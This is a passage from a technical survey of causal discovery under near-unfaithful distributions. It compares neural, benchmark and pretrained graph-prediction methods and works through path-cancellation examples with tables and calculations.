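λ̂ does not converge to λ in some nonlinear systems, although Olko and colleagues state that it does as the sample grows. Suppose Z is standard normal and causes both X and Y, with X = Z² + e1 and Y = Z² + e2. Z d-separates X and Y, but its rank correlation with each of them is zero, so the partial correlation of X and Y given Z stays large. Rank correlation also fails to detect the strong dependence of X on Z. λ̂ can therefore be low because rank correlation is the wrong measure for a system, even when its dependences are strong.

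### Scoring every graph on five variables

When a neural method returns the wrong graph, the optimizer may have failed to find the best-scoring graph, or the best-scoring graph may be wrong. Olko and colleagues use only five variables so that they can rule out the first explanation by scoring all 29,281 possible DAGs.

They generated 90 datasets from random graphs with five variables and an average of about five arrows. Small random networks defined the effects, and the noise was normally distributed. For each variable and each of its 16 possible parent sets, they trained three networks with different random seeds and averaged the log-likelihoods. They tried several network sizes and chose the one that worked best, which was the size that had generated the data. A real user would not know this size, and would not have the computing time to repeat the procedure on a larger graph.

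Even under these favourable conditions, the best-scoring graph was often wrong. The procedure recovered the correct equivalence class in 6 of the 90 datasets with 80 samples, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. The average SHD between the estimated and true CPDAGs fell from about 4 in the smallest samples to just under 2 with 2,500 samples, and then hardly changed.

The datasets that needed more samples had lower λ̂. Those that the procedure solved with only 20 samples averaged about 0.2, with a lot of variation, while those that needed all 8,000 had values below 0.05.

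These results fit the linear theory surprisingly well. With 8,000 samples, a 5% test has 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.03. In the table above, which covers systems of the same kind, 49 of 90 have a λ̂ below 0.03, and the exhaustive procedure failed on 55 of 90. The match could be partly a coincidence because λ̂ is so imprecise, but it suggests that the networks do not do much worse than the available information allows.

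In a second experiment, Olko and colleagues counted the wrong graphs that scored significantly better than the best member of the true equivalence class. They used ten random systems and trained 29 networks per parent set to get a confidence interval for each graph's score.

| Samples | Average number of better-scoring graphs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 45.5 | 398 |
| 2,500 | 7.1 | 36 |
| 8,000 | 1.3 | 11 |

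The confidence intervals reflect only differences between random seeds, because all 29 networks learn from the same data. If the correlation of X1 and X3 is close to zero by chance in a sample, all 29 networks will tend to favour the collider, and its advantage will look significant. Collecting more data, rather than training more networks, can fix this. The average falls by a factor of 35 as the sample grows tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's statement that scaling the data brings minimal improvement.

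The choice of network also affects the error. In a separate comparison on 30 graphs, networks matching those that generated the data had an average SHD of 1.2, while networks with three layers of 16 units averaged 4.0. Some of the error in practice therefore comes from the approximation rather than the data.

### The benchmark and the correlation with λ

Olko and colleagues then compared the four neural methods on the same data, with the same type of network and tuned settings. The table gives the average SHD between CPDAGs over 30 graphs of each size, with the F1-score for the edges in parentheses.

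| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 5.7 (0.60) | 16.9 (0.52) | 45.9 (0.73) |
| BayesDAG | 3.9 (0.78) | 18.3 (0.56) | 51.7 (0.59) |
| DiBS | 2.6 (0.85) | 16.9 (0.61) | 68.0 (0.23) |
| SDCD | 5.4 (0.60) | 20.9 (0.54) | 62.8 (0.55) |

No method was best at every graph size. Olko and colleagues conclude that all the methods predict more than half of the edges incorrectly. That seems too harsh for DiBS, which has an F1-score of 0.85 on five-variable graphs, but the results for larger graphs are clearly poor.

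More data helped these methods less than it helped the exhaustive procedure. On ten-variable graphs, DCDI stopped improving at about 250 samples and DiBS at about 800, while BayesDAG improved only slightly. SDCD kept improving up to 8,000 samples, but at a slowing rate, and it remained worse than DCDI. If weak dependences were the only obstacle, we would expect steady improvement, because larger samples reveal more of them. Olko and colleagues point out that these methods use a single network for each variable while its set of parents keeps changing, which is harder than training a separate network for each parent set. In large samples on five variables, DCDI's average error is also about three times that of exhaustive scoring, so much of DCDI's error probably comes from the optimizer or the shared networks.

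To relate the errors to near-unfaithfulness, Olko and colleagues generated 30 ten-variable graphs and gave each three different sets of functions, making 90 systems. They drew 8,000 samples from each system and compared λ̂ with the average SHD of the four methods. The rank correlation was −0.46, with a p-value of 4 × 10^−6, so the methods tended to make fewer errors on systems further from unfaithful.

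This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a correlation of −0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The p-value also matches what one gets by treating the 90 systems as independent, although they share only 30 graphs.

More seriously, the number of arrows probably affects both quantities. Denser graphs have more d-connected pairs and conditioning sets, so at least one of their partial correlations is more likely to be small. They also have more arrows for a method to miss or reverse, which raises the SHD. The correlation could therefore be negative even if near-unfaithfulness caused none of the errors. Comparing the three systems that share each graph would remove this confounding, but Olko and colleagues report only the pooled correlation.

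Random error in λ̂ creates a bias in the other direction, because it weakens λ̂'s correlation with any other variable. The true relation could therefore be stronger than −0.46. And since λ̂ summarizes all the dependences in a system, we can't use it to tell whether the errors come from weak arrows or from cancellations between strong effects.

### Does the evidence support a new paradigm?

The exhaustive experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the true graph often fails to get the best score even when the search is perfect. Olko and colleagues conclude that progress "within the current paradigm is fundamentally constrained". This could mean that observational data contain too little information, in which case a new kind of algorithm will not help unless it adds assumptions or uses other data. Alternatively, current networks may use the information badly, and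 better estimates of the same score might be enough.

Sypniewski and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, tested the second possibility a few months later. They kept the penalized likelihood but estimated it with TabPFN, a network that other researchers had already trained on many synthetic datasets. Given some rows of a new table, TabPFN predicts the distribution of a variable in the remaining rows without further training. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the graph with the best score. (The next section covers models that predict the graph itself.)

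On the five-variable system, TabPFN's pretrained likelihood was much more accurate than networks trained from scratch. With 500 samples, Sypniewski and colleagues found that an average of 6.4 wrong graphs scored better than the true one when they used networks trained from scratch, and none did when they used TabPFN. Results on larger graphs, again measured by SHD between CPDAGs, were mixed.

| Method | Synthetic, 10 variables | Synthetic, 30 variables | Causal Chambers | SERGIO |
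|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 18.4 | 59.8 | 38 | 30.9 |
| DCDI | 17.3 | 38.9 | 49 | 29.1 |
| Pretrained likelihood | 1.4 | 17.5 | 44 | 31.6 |

The ten-variable synthetic graphs have about 20 arrows, so an empty graph would have an SHD of about 20. PC and DCDI barely improve on that. The pretrained likelihood removes most of the error without changing the score, so at least for this kind of data, a lack of information in the sample was not the main cause of DCDI's failures. Calling the estimation errors "unavoidable" was therefore too strong.

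But the advantage disappears on the other two datasets, which come from Causal Chambers, a physical device with a known causal graph, and SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity. Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that TabPFN does well on the synthetic data because its training data came from similar causal models. If so, it relies on an additional assumption about what the functions tend to look like, which real data may not satisfy.

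The pretrained likelihood does not remove the limit either. With 2,000 samples, its median standard deviation across training sets was 0.005, several times the gap of 0.001 in the near-cancellation example. The five-variable comparison used only one system, and Sypniewski and colleagues do not report the system's λ, so it may not have been close to unfaithful.

Together, the two papers support the conclusion that better likelihood estimates can remove many of the errors on familiar kinds of data, which is a more modest advance than a paradigm shift. When a linear normal model has a near-cancellation, no estimate based on 500 observational samples can reliably separate the triangle from the collider.

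### Cancelling effects on purpose

A correlation across random systems cannot isolate the effect of unfaithfulness, but a benchmark can do so by creating cancellations deliberately. Yi and colleagues tested 12 discovery methods under eight violations of their assumptions, one of which was exact path cancellation. In each triangle with arrows Xi → Xj → Xk and Xi → Xk, they set the mechanisms so that the direct effect of Xi on Xk cancels the indirect one. For example,

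X1 = U1,  X2 = f(X1) + U2,  X3 = f(X1) − X2 + U3

Substituting the second equation into the third gives X3 = U3 − U2, which does not depend on X1.

The main experiments used ten-variable graphs with about two arrows per variable, and ten datasets of 2,000 samples for each setting. In the linear systems, all coefficients had absolute values between 0.5 and 2 before any cancellation, and all noise terms had a variance of one. Yi and colleagues also tested standardized variables, each rescaled to have a variance of one. In these experiments, GOLEM, NoCurl and DAGMA are linear methods related to NOTEARS. A lower SHD means the estimated graph is closer to the true one.

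| Method (linear data) | Original data | With cancellation | Standardized, no cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| GOLEM | 1.4 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| NoCurl | 2.0 | 2.2 | 27.2 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 2.1 | 17.9 |

The differentiable methods remained far more accurate than PC and GES when effects cancelled. Their error increased slightly, but within the range expected by chance for ten datasets. Standardizing the variables, which changes no correlation, reduced their accuracy far more than the cancellations did.

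The reason is that NOTEARS and its relatives use information that PC ignores. NOTEARS minimizes the total squared prediction error instead of maximizing a likelihood with a separate variance for each variable. When all noise terms have equal variance, this total is smallest for the true graph, whether or not the distribution is faithful. We can check this in the exact-cancellation example:

| Graph | Residual variances of X1, X2, X3 | Sum | Product |
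|---|---|---|---|
| True triangle | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong collider | 1, 0.8, 1.25 | 3.05 | 1 |

A Gaussian likelihood with free noise variances depends on the product of the residual variances, which is the same for both graphs, while squared error depends on their sum, which is smaller for the true graph. In the near-cancellation example, assuming equal noise variances raises the log-likelihood gap between the graphs from 0.001 to about 0.026 per sample.

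After standardization, the noise variances in the exact-cancellation example are 1, 0.61 and 0.8, and the squared error is the same whether X1 causes X2 or X2 causes X1. Units of measurement are usually arbitrary, so few real datasets justify assuming equal noise variances. *Likelihood-based Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) proposes a regularized likelihood score that does not depend on the scale of the variables and can identify the sparsest model. This solves the problem of standardization, but the score does not use the scale information that protected NOTEARS from cancellations, and in the exact-cancellation example the sparsest model is the wrong collider.

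After the cancellation, X3 still has X1 and X2 as parents and U3 as its noise in the true graph, so all noise variances are still one and the guarantee for equal variances still holds. Yi and colleagues instead attribute the small loss of accuracy to unequal noise. They argue that the noise in X3 becomes U3 − U2, with a variance of two, so the guarantee no longer applies, but this treats X3 as a variable without parents. The loss is so small that the results fit equal variances better.

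Cancellation often made the task easier when effects were nonlinear. Yi and colleagues drew the nonlinear functions from a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random smooth curves. CAM is a non-neural method that assumes additive effects, and the last three methods use neural networks.

| Method (nonlinear data) | Original data | With cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 17.1 | 15.4 |
| GES | 16.2 | 15.0 |
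| CAM | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| NOTEARS-MLP | 12.4 | 11.4 |
| GraN-DAG | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| DAGMA | 13.5 | 8.6 |

Yi and colleagues suggest that cancelling some effects makes the structure of sparse graphs easier to infer. The neural methods made many errors even without cancellations. CAM was much more accurate, but its assumptions matched the generated functions unusually well, and its error rose to 12.4 when the functions were random neural networks instead.

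### Stepwise cancellation in time series

Exact cancellation is only the extreme case. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tests ten methods for time series against 33 kinds of violation, increasing the severity of each in five steps. The tests use five or seven variables and 250 or 1,000 time steps, for a total of about 30 million runs.

Three of the violations concern faithfulness. Two of them are path cancellations, one among effects within the same time step and one among effects with a delay. For variables Xj, Xk and Xi, the equations without the time indices are

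Xk = 2v·Xj + noise,  Xi = (−v + d)·Xj + 0.5·Xk + noise

where v is a random number between 0.3 and 0.5. The indirect effect is 2v × 0.5 = v, so the total effect is exactly d. Stein and colleagues lower d from 0.2 to 0. If v = 0.4, the last two steps have the same coefficients as the near-cancellation and exact-cancellation examples. The correlations below follow from the equations if all noise variances are one and no other variables interfere.

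| Total effect d | Direct coefficient | Correlation of Xj and Xi | Partial correlation given Xk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.30 |

As the cancellation becomes more complete, the direct arrow gets stronger. It becomes harder to find for a method that starts with simple correlations, but easier for one that regresses each variable on all the earlier ones. In the delayed version, the time order is known, so this regression recovers the direct effect without assuming faithfulness. Within a single time step, the order is unknown, and the wrong collider is again a plausible alternative.

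The third violation weakens all the effects instead of cancelling them. The coefficients are between 0.12 and 0.24 in absolute value in the mildest step, and between 0.03 and 0.05 in the most severe. A test at the 5% level detects a correlation of 0.04 in only about a quarter of samples with 1,000 independent observations, and in about a tenth of samples with 250, so no method could reliably recover most of these arrows.

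Stein and colleagues summarize each method by its average SHD divided by the number of true arrows, over all 33 violations. Dynotears and NTS-NOTEARS extend the NOTEARS approach to time series, while PCMCI and PCMCI+ extend PC. VARLiNGAM and GVAR use linear regression on past values.

| Method | Delayed effects | Effects within a time step |
|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| GVAR | 0.42 | not estimated |
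| Dynotears | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| PCMCI | 0.60 | not estimated |

The methods based on optimization or regression did better than those based on independence tests. The value of 1.00 for PCMCI+ is misleading because the method leaves some edges undirected, and the scoring rule then does not allow a value below 1. Only three of the 33 violations concern faithfulness, so these averages mostly reflect problems such as measurement noise and missing data. Stein and colleagues chose the severity steps separately for each violation and warn against comparing scores directly across violations.

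All these results come from methods tuned using the true graphs, which someone with real data does not have. Yi and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset, and Stein and colleagues chose the settings with the best average performance. When Stein and colleagues averaged over all the settings they tried, NTS-NOTEARS's score for delayed effects worsened from 0.45 to 0.63, while PCMCI's changed only from 0.60 to 0.61.

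### Why the benchmarks reach different conclusions

Yi and colleagues describe differentiable methods as robust to cancellations, while Olko and colleagues conclude that near-unfaithfulness directly undermines them. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Yi and colleagues call a method robust if it performs well compared with other methods when an assumption fails, whereas Olko and colleagues measure how far a method's graphs are from the truth. Their results on nonlinear data are not so different, and neither set is good. Without any deliberate cancellation, the neural methods of Yi and colleagues had an average SHD of 12 to 14 on ten-variable graphs, compared with 17 to 21 in the benchmark of Olko and colleagues. These values are only roughly comparable because the generated functions and scoring rules differ.

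The strong results in Yi and colleagues' study come from linear data with equal noise variances. The methods that Olko and colleagues tested fit each noise variance separately, so they cannot exploit that equality. In TCD-Arena, time order helps similarly with delayed effects. Neither advantage applies when a researcher has variables measured at a single point in time and in arbitrary units.

The "faithful" data used for comparison may also be nearly unfaithful. Yi and colleagues exclude weak coefficients from their original linear data, but strong effects can still nearly cancel, as they often did in dense graphs in simulations by Uhler and colleagues. PC already had an SHD of 12.4 on Yi and colleagues' original data, and exact cancellations raised it only to 13.9. If many effects in the original data were already close to cancelling, making some of the cancellations exact would not change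 much.

None of the three studies isolates the effect of near-cancellation. Olko and colleagues compare systems that also differ in density and arrow strength. Yi and colleagues use only exact cancellations, and in TCD-Arena the direct effect grows as the total effect shrinks. A cleaner test would fix the graph and the direct coefficient, use unequal noise variances, and change only the strength of the indirect path.

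## Models pretrained to predict causal graphs

Amortized causal discovery trains a single network in advance on simulated data and reuses it for every dataset, whereas the methods in the previous section train new networks each time. The trained network predicts the graph without independence tests or a search. Users don't have to state a faithfulness assumption, but they make a similar one when they accept the simulator, because the network learns from it how often a near-zero correlation comes from a missing arrow and how often from effects that cancel.

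### From simulated datasets to a graph

Training repeats four steps, thousands or millions of times:

1. Draw a random graph.
2. Draw a function and a noise distribution for each variable.
3. Simulate a dataset from them.
4. Give the dataset to the network, compare the predicted arrows with the true ones, and adjust the network's weights.

Two papers from 2022 established this approach. *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* introduced CSIvA, a transformer that reads observational and experimental samples and outputs a graph. In *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, Lorch, Sussex and colleagues introduced AVICI, whose layers alternate between comparing variables and comparing samples. AVICI predicts the same arrows between variables regardless of the order of the data's rows and columns.

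AVICI's training maximizes the average of log q(G | D) over simulated pairs of a graph G and a dataset D, where q(G | D) is the probability that the network assigns to G given D. For any given dataset, this average is highest when q equals the posterior p(G | D), the probability of each graph if the simulator had produced the data. An ideal network would therefore perform Bayesian inference with the simulator as its prior. Training requires only a program that can generate data, not a formula for the likelihood, so Lorch and colleagues could also train on a simulator of gene regulation.

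AVICI predicts a separate probability for each arrow. At best, it returns each arrow's posterior probability, which loses information about how the arrows depend on each other. If the data show that three variables form a triangle but leave all six acyclic orientations equally likely, each of the six possible arrows gets 50%. The output would be the same if each arrow were independently present with probability 50%. CSIvA can represent the difference because it predicts the entries of the graph one after another.

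### The training data as a prior

Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested how CSIvA performs on data that do not resemble its training data. They retrained it on the smallest possible problem, in which one of two variables causes the other. Neither graph implies any independences, so only the shape of the functions and the noise can reveal the direction. They trained each network on 15,000 datasets of 1,500 samples and tested it on 1,500 new datasets. With two variables, SHD is the proportion of wrong answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

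| Training data | Test data | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| One type of function | Same type | Mostly near 0 |
| One type of function | Different type | About 0.5 |
| Mixture of function types | Linear or nonlinear | About 0.2 |
| Mixture of six noise types | Most of those noise types | Below 0.1 |
| Linear or nonlinear, normal noise | Linear, normal noise | About 0.5 |

The mixtures of functions helped even though the total number of training datasets stayed at 15,000. It was hard to predict how a network trained on a single noise distribution would perform on others. No training can fix the failure in the last row, because linear data with normal noise contain no information about the causal direction.

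One of their experiments used a linear model in which X causes Y and a nonlinear model in which Y causes X, with noise chosen so that both generate exactly the same distribution. A network trained on only one of the models predicted that model's direction, while a network trained on an equal mix of the two had an error of 0.5. The test data followed the same distribution each time, so the answer depended only on the training mixture. This is directly relevant to cancellation because the exactly cancelling triangle and the collider X1 → X2 ← X3 also generate the same distribution as each other.

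Lorch and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that AVICI stays reliable when the graphs, function parameters and noise differ substantially from those in training. But they kept the general class of functions fixed, whereas Montagna and colleagues changed it. The two-variable problem is also unusually hard, because larger graphs have conditional independences, which provide information that depends less on the shape of the functions. Accuracy on larger graphs therefore probably wouldn't drop all the way to guessing.

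Weak arrows and cancellations play little part in the two-variable experiments. Montagna and colleagues drew linear coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 3 to avoid nearly unfaithful effects. If the cause and the noise have equal variance, every linear correlation then has an absolute value of at least 0.45. With only two variables, there is no second path to cancel the first.

### The models of 2026

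Several groups have since built larger versions, which they call foundation models. *CDFM* (2026) trains on many kinds of simulated mechanisms, all chosen so that the data can in principle identify the graph. *Arrow* (2026) always returns a DAG, so it has to choose a direction for every edge even when the data leave the direction open. (The term "causal foundation model" also covers networks that estimate the effect of a given treatment without predicting a graph. These are the main subject of Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*.)

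In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a network with 139 million parameters for 300 rounds of about 15,200 simulated datasets each. The datasets had 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 samples. Besides the raw data, the network receives 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including correlations, partial correlations and measures of asymmetry. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained the network without these statistics, its average F1-score fell from 0.53 to 0.17, so the network still depends heavily on the kind of quantity that PC tests.

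They compared it with other methods on 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets. In the table, TabCausal is another pretrained model, and GRaSP is a faster method related to the sparsest permutation algorithm. The last column is the SHD divided by the number of variables.

| Method | F1, directed edges | F1, skeleton | SHD per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
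| CDFM | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| AVICI | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Arrow | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| GRaSP | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| GES | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| PC | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.31 |

The classical methods are closer than the last column suggests, because the scoring compares every output with the true DAG and counts each undirected edge as one error. Guessing the edge's direction at random would add only half an error on average. On ASIA, a medical network with eight variables, PC found all eight edges and added none, but left three undirected and got an SHD of 3. FoundCause also found all eight, reversed one and got an SHD of 1. Results also varied greatly between datasets. On observational measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells, FoundCause found 9 of the 17 edges but gave only one of them the right direction.

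*DCD-PFN* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pretraining for only part of the task. Its network predicts the Markov blanket of each variable (parents, children and the children's other parents). A fixed procedure then hides some members of the blanket and runs the network again. If Y drops out of X's blanket when Z is hidden, the procedure marks X and Y as not adjacent and Z as their common effect.

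In the near-cancellation example (a12 = 0.8, a23 = 0.5, a13 = −0.35), this reasoning leads to the same error as PC. X3 belongs to the blanket of X1 because their partial correlation given X2 is −0.26. When the procedure hides X2, the correlation between X1 and X3 is only 0.045, and with 500 samples the network would probably drop X3 from the blanket. The procedure would then remove the edge between X1 and X3 and return X1 → X2 ← X3.

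Guan and colleagues' synthetic test could not reveal this problem. They built each graph by attaching every new variable to one existing variable, which produces a tree, and a tree has no parallel paths whose effects could cancel. With ten variables, DCD-PFN had an F1-score of 0.43, against 0.26 for AVICI and 0.13 for PC with a nonlinear independence test. Its precision was 0.95 but its recall was only 0.29, so even without path cancellation it found between two and three of the nine edges on average.

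The rankings also depend on the benchmark. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared classical, neural and pretrained methods on 1,200 simulated systems, of which 1,000 were standard synthetic models, 100 described real-world processes and 100 used scientific formulas. No method led in every group, and good results on the synthetic models did not reliably carry over to the others. They warn that a pretrained model may score well because its training simulator resembles the test simulator. (The same team developed TabCausal, one of the models that this warning concerns.)

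### An ideal predictor near a cancellation

We can calculate what a perfectly trained network should answer in the near-cancellation example. Suppose the simulator produces the triangle and the collider equally often and draws everything except the correlation ρ between X1 and X3 in the same way for both. Suppose also that the sample correlation r in 500 samples equals the true value of 0.0447.

1. In a sample of size n, r is approximately normal around ρ with standard deviation 1/√n.
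2. In the collider, ρ is zero. The probability density of the observed r is then √(n/2π) · exp(−n·r²/2), which is 8.9 × 0.61 ≈ 5.4.
3. In the triangle, ρ varies from one simulated system to the next. Averaging over these values gives approximately the prior density of ρ near zero, which we set to 1.
4. The odds are therefore 5.4 to 1 in favour of the collider, a probability of 84%.

The odds favor the collider over the triangle because the collider predicts a correlation near zero in every sample, while the triangle is compatible with almost any correlation, so only a small share of its probability falls near zero. If r stays at 0.0447 while the sample grows, the odds change as follows.

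| Samples | Odds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 to 1 for the collider |
| 500 | 5.4 to 1 for the collider |
| 1,000 | 4.6 to 1 for the collider |
| 2,000 | 2.4 to 1 for the collider |
| 3,100 | Even |
| 5,000 | 5.3 to 1 for the triangle |
| 10,000 | About 550 to 1 for the triangle |

In practice r varies between samples. With 500 samples from this system, the ideal predictor favours the wrong graph about 86% of the time, and with 3,100 samples, about half the time. BIC behaves similarly, reaching an even split at about 4,200 samples.

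The two assumptions about the prior don't seem to exaggerate the problem. With coefficients uniform between −1 and 1 and equal noise variances, the density of ρ at zero falls from 1 to about 0.57, and the odds for the collider rise to about 9 to 1. Equal prior odds correspond to random graphs in which each pair of variables has a 25% chance of an arrow. If we keep the density at 1, a 10% chance raises the odds for the collider to 16 to 1, and a 50% chance lowers them to 1.8 to 1.

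An ideal version of AVICI would convert the 84% into probabilities for single arrows. If the six orientations of the triangle are equally likely, X1 → X2 and X3 → X2 each get 92%, and the other four possible arrows get 8% each. With the usual threshold of 50%, the output is the collider. This output correctly includes X1 → X2 but misses the other two true arrows, which get only 8% each.

A real network also has to learn how these odds depend on the sample size. FoundCause trains on datasets of at most 599 samples. At that size, the ideal answer switches to the triangle when |r| exceeds about 0.09, but with 10,000 samples it should switch at 0.027. The network receives the sample size as an input, but it has no training examples from which to learn the lower cut-off.

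### Calibrated on average and wrong on balanced systems

A predictor is calibrated if it is right in 84% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 84%, and likewise for every other probability. The ideal predictor is calibrated over its simulator by construction. Suppose the simulator generates 1,000 colliders and 1,000 triangles, with 500 samples from each. The sample correlation of X1 and X3 will be below 0.045 in absolute value for about 680 colliders and 90 triangles. About 88% of these datasets therefore come from colliders, which matches the average probability of a collider that the predictor gives for them.

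If the same predictor is applied to 1,000 triangles in which some mechanism holds the correlation near 0.045, as may happen in organisms that buffer outside disturbances, it wrongly favours the collider in about 860 of them. A calibration check on the simulator would not reveal the problem, because only about 5% of triangles with uniform coefficients are this close to a cancellation. If a mechanism makes the cancellation exact, more data make the error worse. With a sample correlation of zero, the odds for the collider are 9 to 1 at 500 samples, 40 to 1 at 10,000 and 400 to 1 at a million.

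In linear data with normal noise, a small sample contains nothing that would distinguish a near-cancellation from a true independence. The network can therefore learn how often near-cancellations occur but not which datasets contain them, even though they are common in larger random graphs and the simulator labels them correctly.

A simulator's design can also build in something like faithfulness. When FoundCause's simulator hides a common cause of two variables, it labels the pair as confounded, but it removes the label if their correlation is below 0.1 in absolute value. In the smoking example of Robins and colleagues, a hidden cause exactly offsets the effect of smoking on disease, leaving the two uncorrelated. The simulator would keep the arrow from smoking to disease but label the pair as unconfounded, so the network would learn to predict no confounding in cases where confounding cancels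 an effect.

FoundCause's probabilities are not meant to be exact posteriors. Its training loss gives true arrows up to five times the weight of absent ones, to compensate for their rarity. If we ignore the other terms in the loss, a weight of five makes 50% the best output for an arrow whose true probability is one in six. The weighting makes the network less likely to miss weak arrows but more likely to add false ones.

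### Adding cancelling systems to the training data

If networks fail on cancelling systems because the simulator rarely produces them, an obvious remedy is to produce more. We can test this with the same calculation. Let w be the share of training triangles whose effects cancel exactly, and let L be the density of r under the collider, which was 5.4 above. A cancelling triangle has the same distribution as a collider, so the odds for the collider become

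L / (w·L + 1 − w)

| Share of triangles that cancel | Near-cancellation, 500 samples, r = 0.045 | True collider, a million samples, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.8 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 100% | Even | Even |

Usefully, the predictor becomes less confident in the wrong graph, as the middle column shows. But with 10% cancelling triangles, the odds for a real collider can never rise much above 10 to 1, however much data we collect (last column). The predictor rates the triangle as more probable in the near-cancellation example only if the simulator produces cancelling triangles more often than colliders, and then it also does so when the collider is true. Missing real colliders would be a serious loss, because they are the main source of arrow directions in observational data.

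Montagna and colleagues' two-variable experiment shows the same trade-off in a trained network. Training the network on both of the indistinguishable models removed its bias towards one of them, but also its ability to identify either.

FoundCause does something similar on a small scale. It replays simulated datasets on which it was confidently wrong and gives them double weight. In each round, these replace about 2,200 of the roughly 13,000 datasets with more than two variables. The replayed datasets should include some chance cancellations. By the same reasoning, replaying them should shift the network towards the unlikely explanation when a dataset is ambiguous, and make it somewhat less accurate on ordinary data.

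The loss of confidence is a smaller problem in some settings. If the training systems cancel only approximately, it disappears once the sample is large enough to distinguish them from colliders. If the noise is not normal or the functions are not linear, the triangle and the collider can have different distributions even when the correlation is exactly zero, so a network could learn to tell them apart. Someone who studies a field where balancing mechanisms are common should want a simulator that contains them, since 2 to 1 may be the correct answer there.

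### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested a pretrained graph predictor for ordinary tabular data on a series of systems progressively closer to cancellation. Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that real data often nearly violate faithfulness and that amortized methods share the limits of classical ones, but they report no test of this. *CausalArena* breaks down its results by properties such as graph family, mechanism and noise, but not by closeness to unfaithfulness. The four methods in *Since Faithfulness Fails* fit each dataset separately, and Sypniewski and colleagues used a pretrained network to score graphs, not to predict them.

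The closest existing design is the graded path cancellation in the time-series benchmark of Stein and colleagues. They plan to add deterministic relations, XOR relations and mixtures of causal models.

A similar series of three-variable tables would be easy to generate for FoundCause or AVICI, and the results could be compared with the calculation above. If a model predicted the triangle from 500 samples of standardized, linear, normal data, it would also have to predict the triangle for many true colliders.

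## Interventions, multiple datasets and functional form as substitutes for faithfulness

In a linear model with normal noise, an exact cancellation gives the triangle with arrows X1 → X2, X2 → X3 and X1 → X3 the same distribution as the collider X1 → X2 ← X3. Analysing that distribution cannot distinguish the two graphs without further assumptions, but experiments can, and data from related systems sometimes can. If the noise is not normal or the effects are not linear, the two graphs may not share a distribution.

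### Changing one variable while holding another fixed

In the exact-cancellation example (a12 = 0.8, a23 = 0.5, a13 = −0.4), if an experimenter raises X1 by one unit, X3 does not change because the effect through X2 offsets the direct effect. If the experimenter raises X1 by one unit while holding X2 fixed, only the direct effect remains and X3 falls by 0.4.

Mazaheri and colleagues base a discovery method on experiments like these. They use hard interventions, which give a variable a new value or distribution and cut it off from its causes, as a gene knockout does. An intervention's change set contains every variable whose distribution changes. Only the manipulated variables and their descendants can be in this set.

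B is a "most immediate child" of A if the arrow A → B is the only directed path from A to B, so that no other path can cancel it. Every variable with children has at least one, because any longer path from A to a child must first pass through another child earlier in the causal order, and the earliest child has none before it.

Intervention-immediacy (II) faithfulness requires that an intervention on A changes all of A's most immediate children. This must also hold when the experimenter keeps other variables fixed, which blocks the paths through them and can give A more most immediate children. In the cancelling triangle, X2 is at first the only most immediate child of X1, and X3 becomes one when X2 is fixed, so the triangle satisfies II faithfulness.

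Their algorithm has two steps:

1. Intervene on each variable alone and draw an arrow to every variable that changes. Then add an arrow from each variable to everything it can reach along these arrows.
2. For each arrow, hold the other current parents of its endpoint fixed and intervene on its starting variable. Delete the arrow if the endpoint does not change.

The table shows what happens in the cancelling triangle when each intervention raises a variable by one unit.

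| Experiment | Change in X2 | Change in X3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X1 | 0.8 | 0 | Draw X1 → X2 |
| Raise X2 | 1 | 0.5 | Draw X2 → X3 |
| Raise X3 | 0 | 1 | No arrow from X3 |
| Raise X1 with X2 fixed | 0 | −0.4 | Keep X1 → X3 |
| Raise X2 with X1 fixed | 1 | 0.5 | Keep X2 → X3 |

The single interventions reveal only the chain X1 → X2 → X3. The algorithm then adds X1 → X3 because a directed path connects X1 to X3, and the fourth experiment confirms this arrow. If the direct effect were zero, X3 would not change in that experiment and the algorithm would delete the arrow. Raising X2 alone is enough to rule out the collider, in which X2 has no effect on X3.

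Raising X1 while holding X2 fixed also makes near-cancellations easier to handle. With a13 = −0.35, raising X1 by one standard deviation lowers X3 by 0.35. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 150 samples with the change and 150 without it, whereas detecting the observational correlation of X1 and X3 takes about 3,900.

### Why cancellations drop out of the assumption

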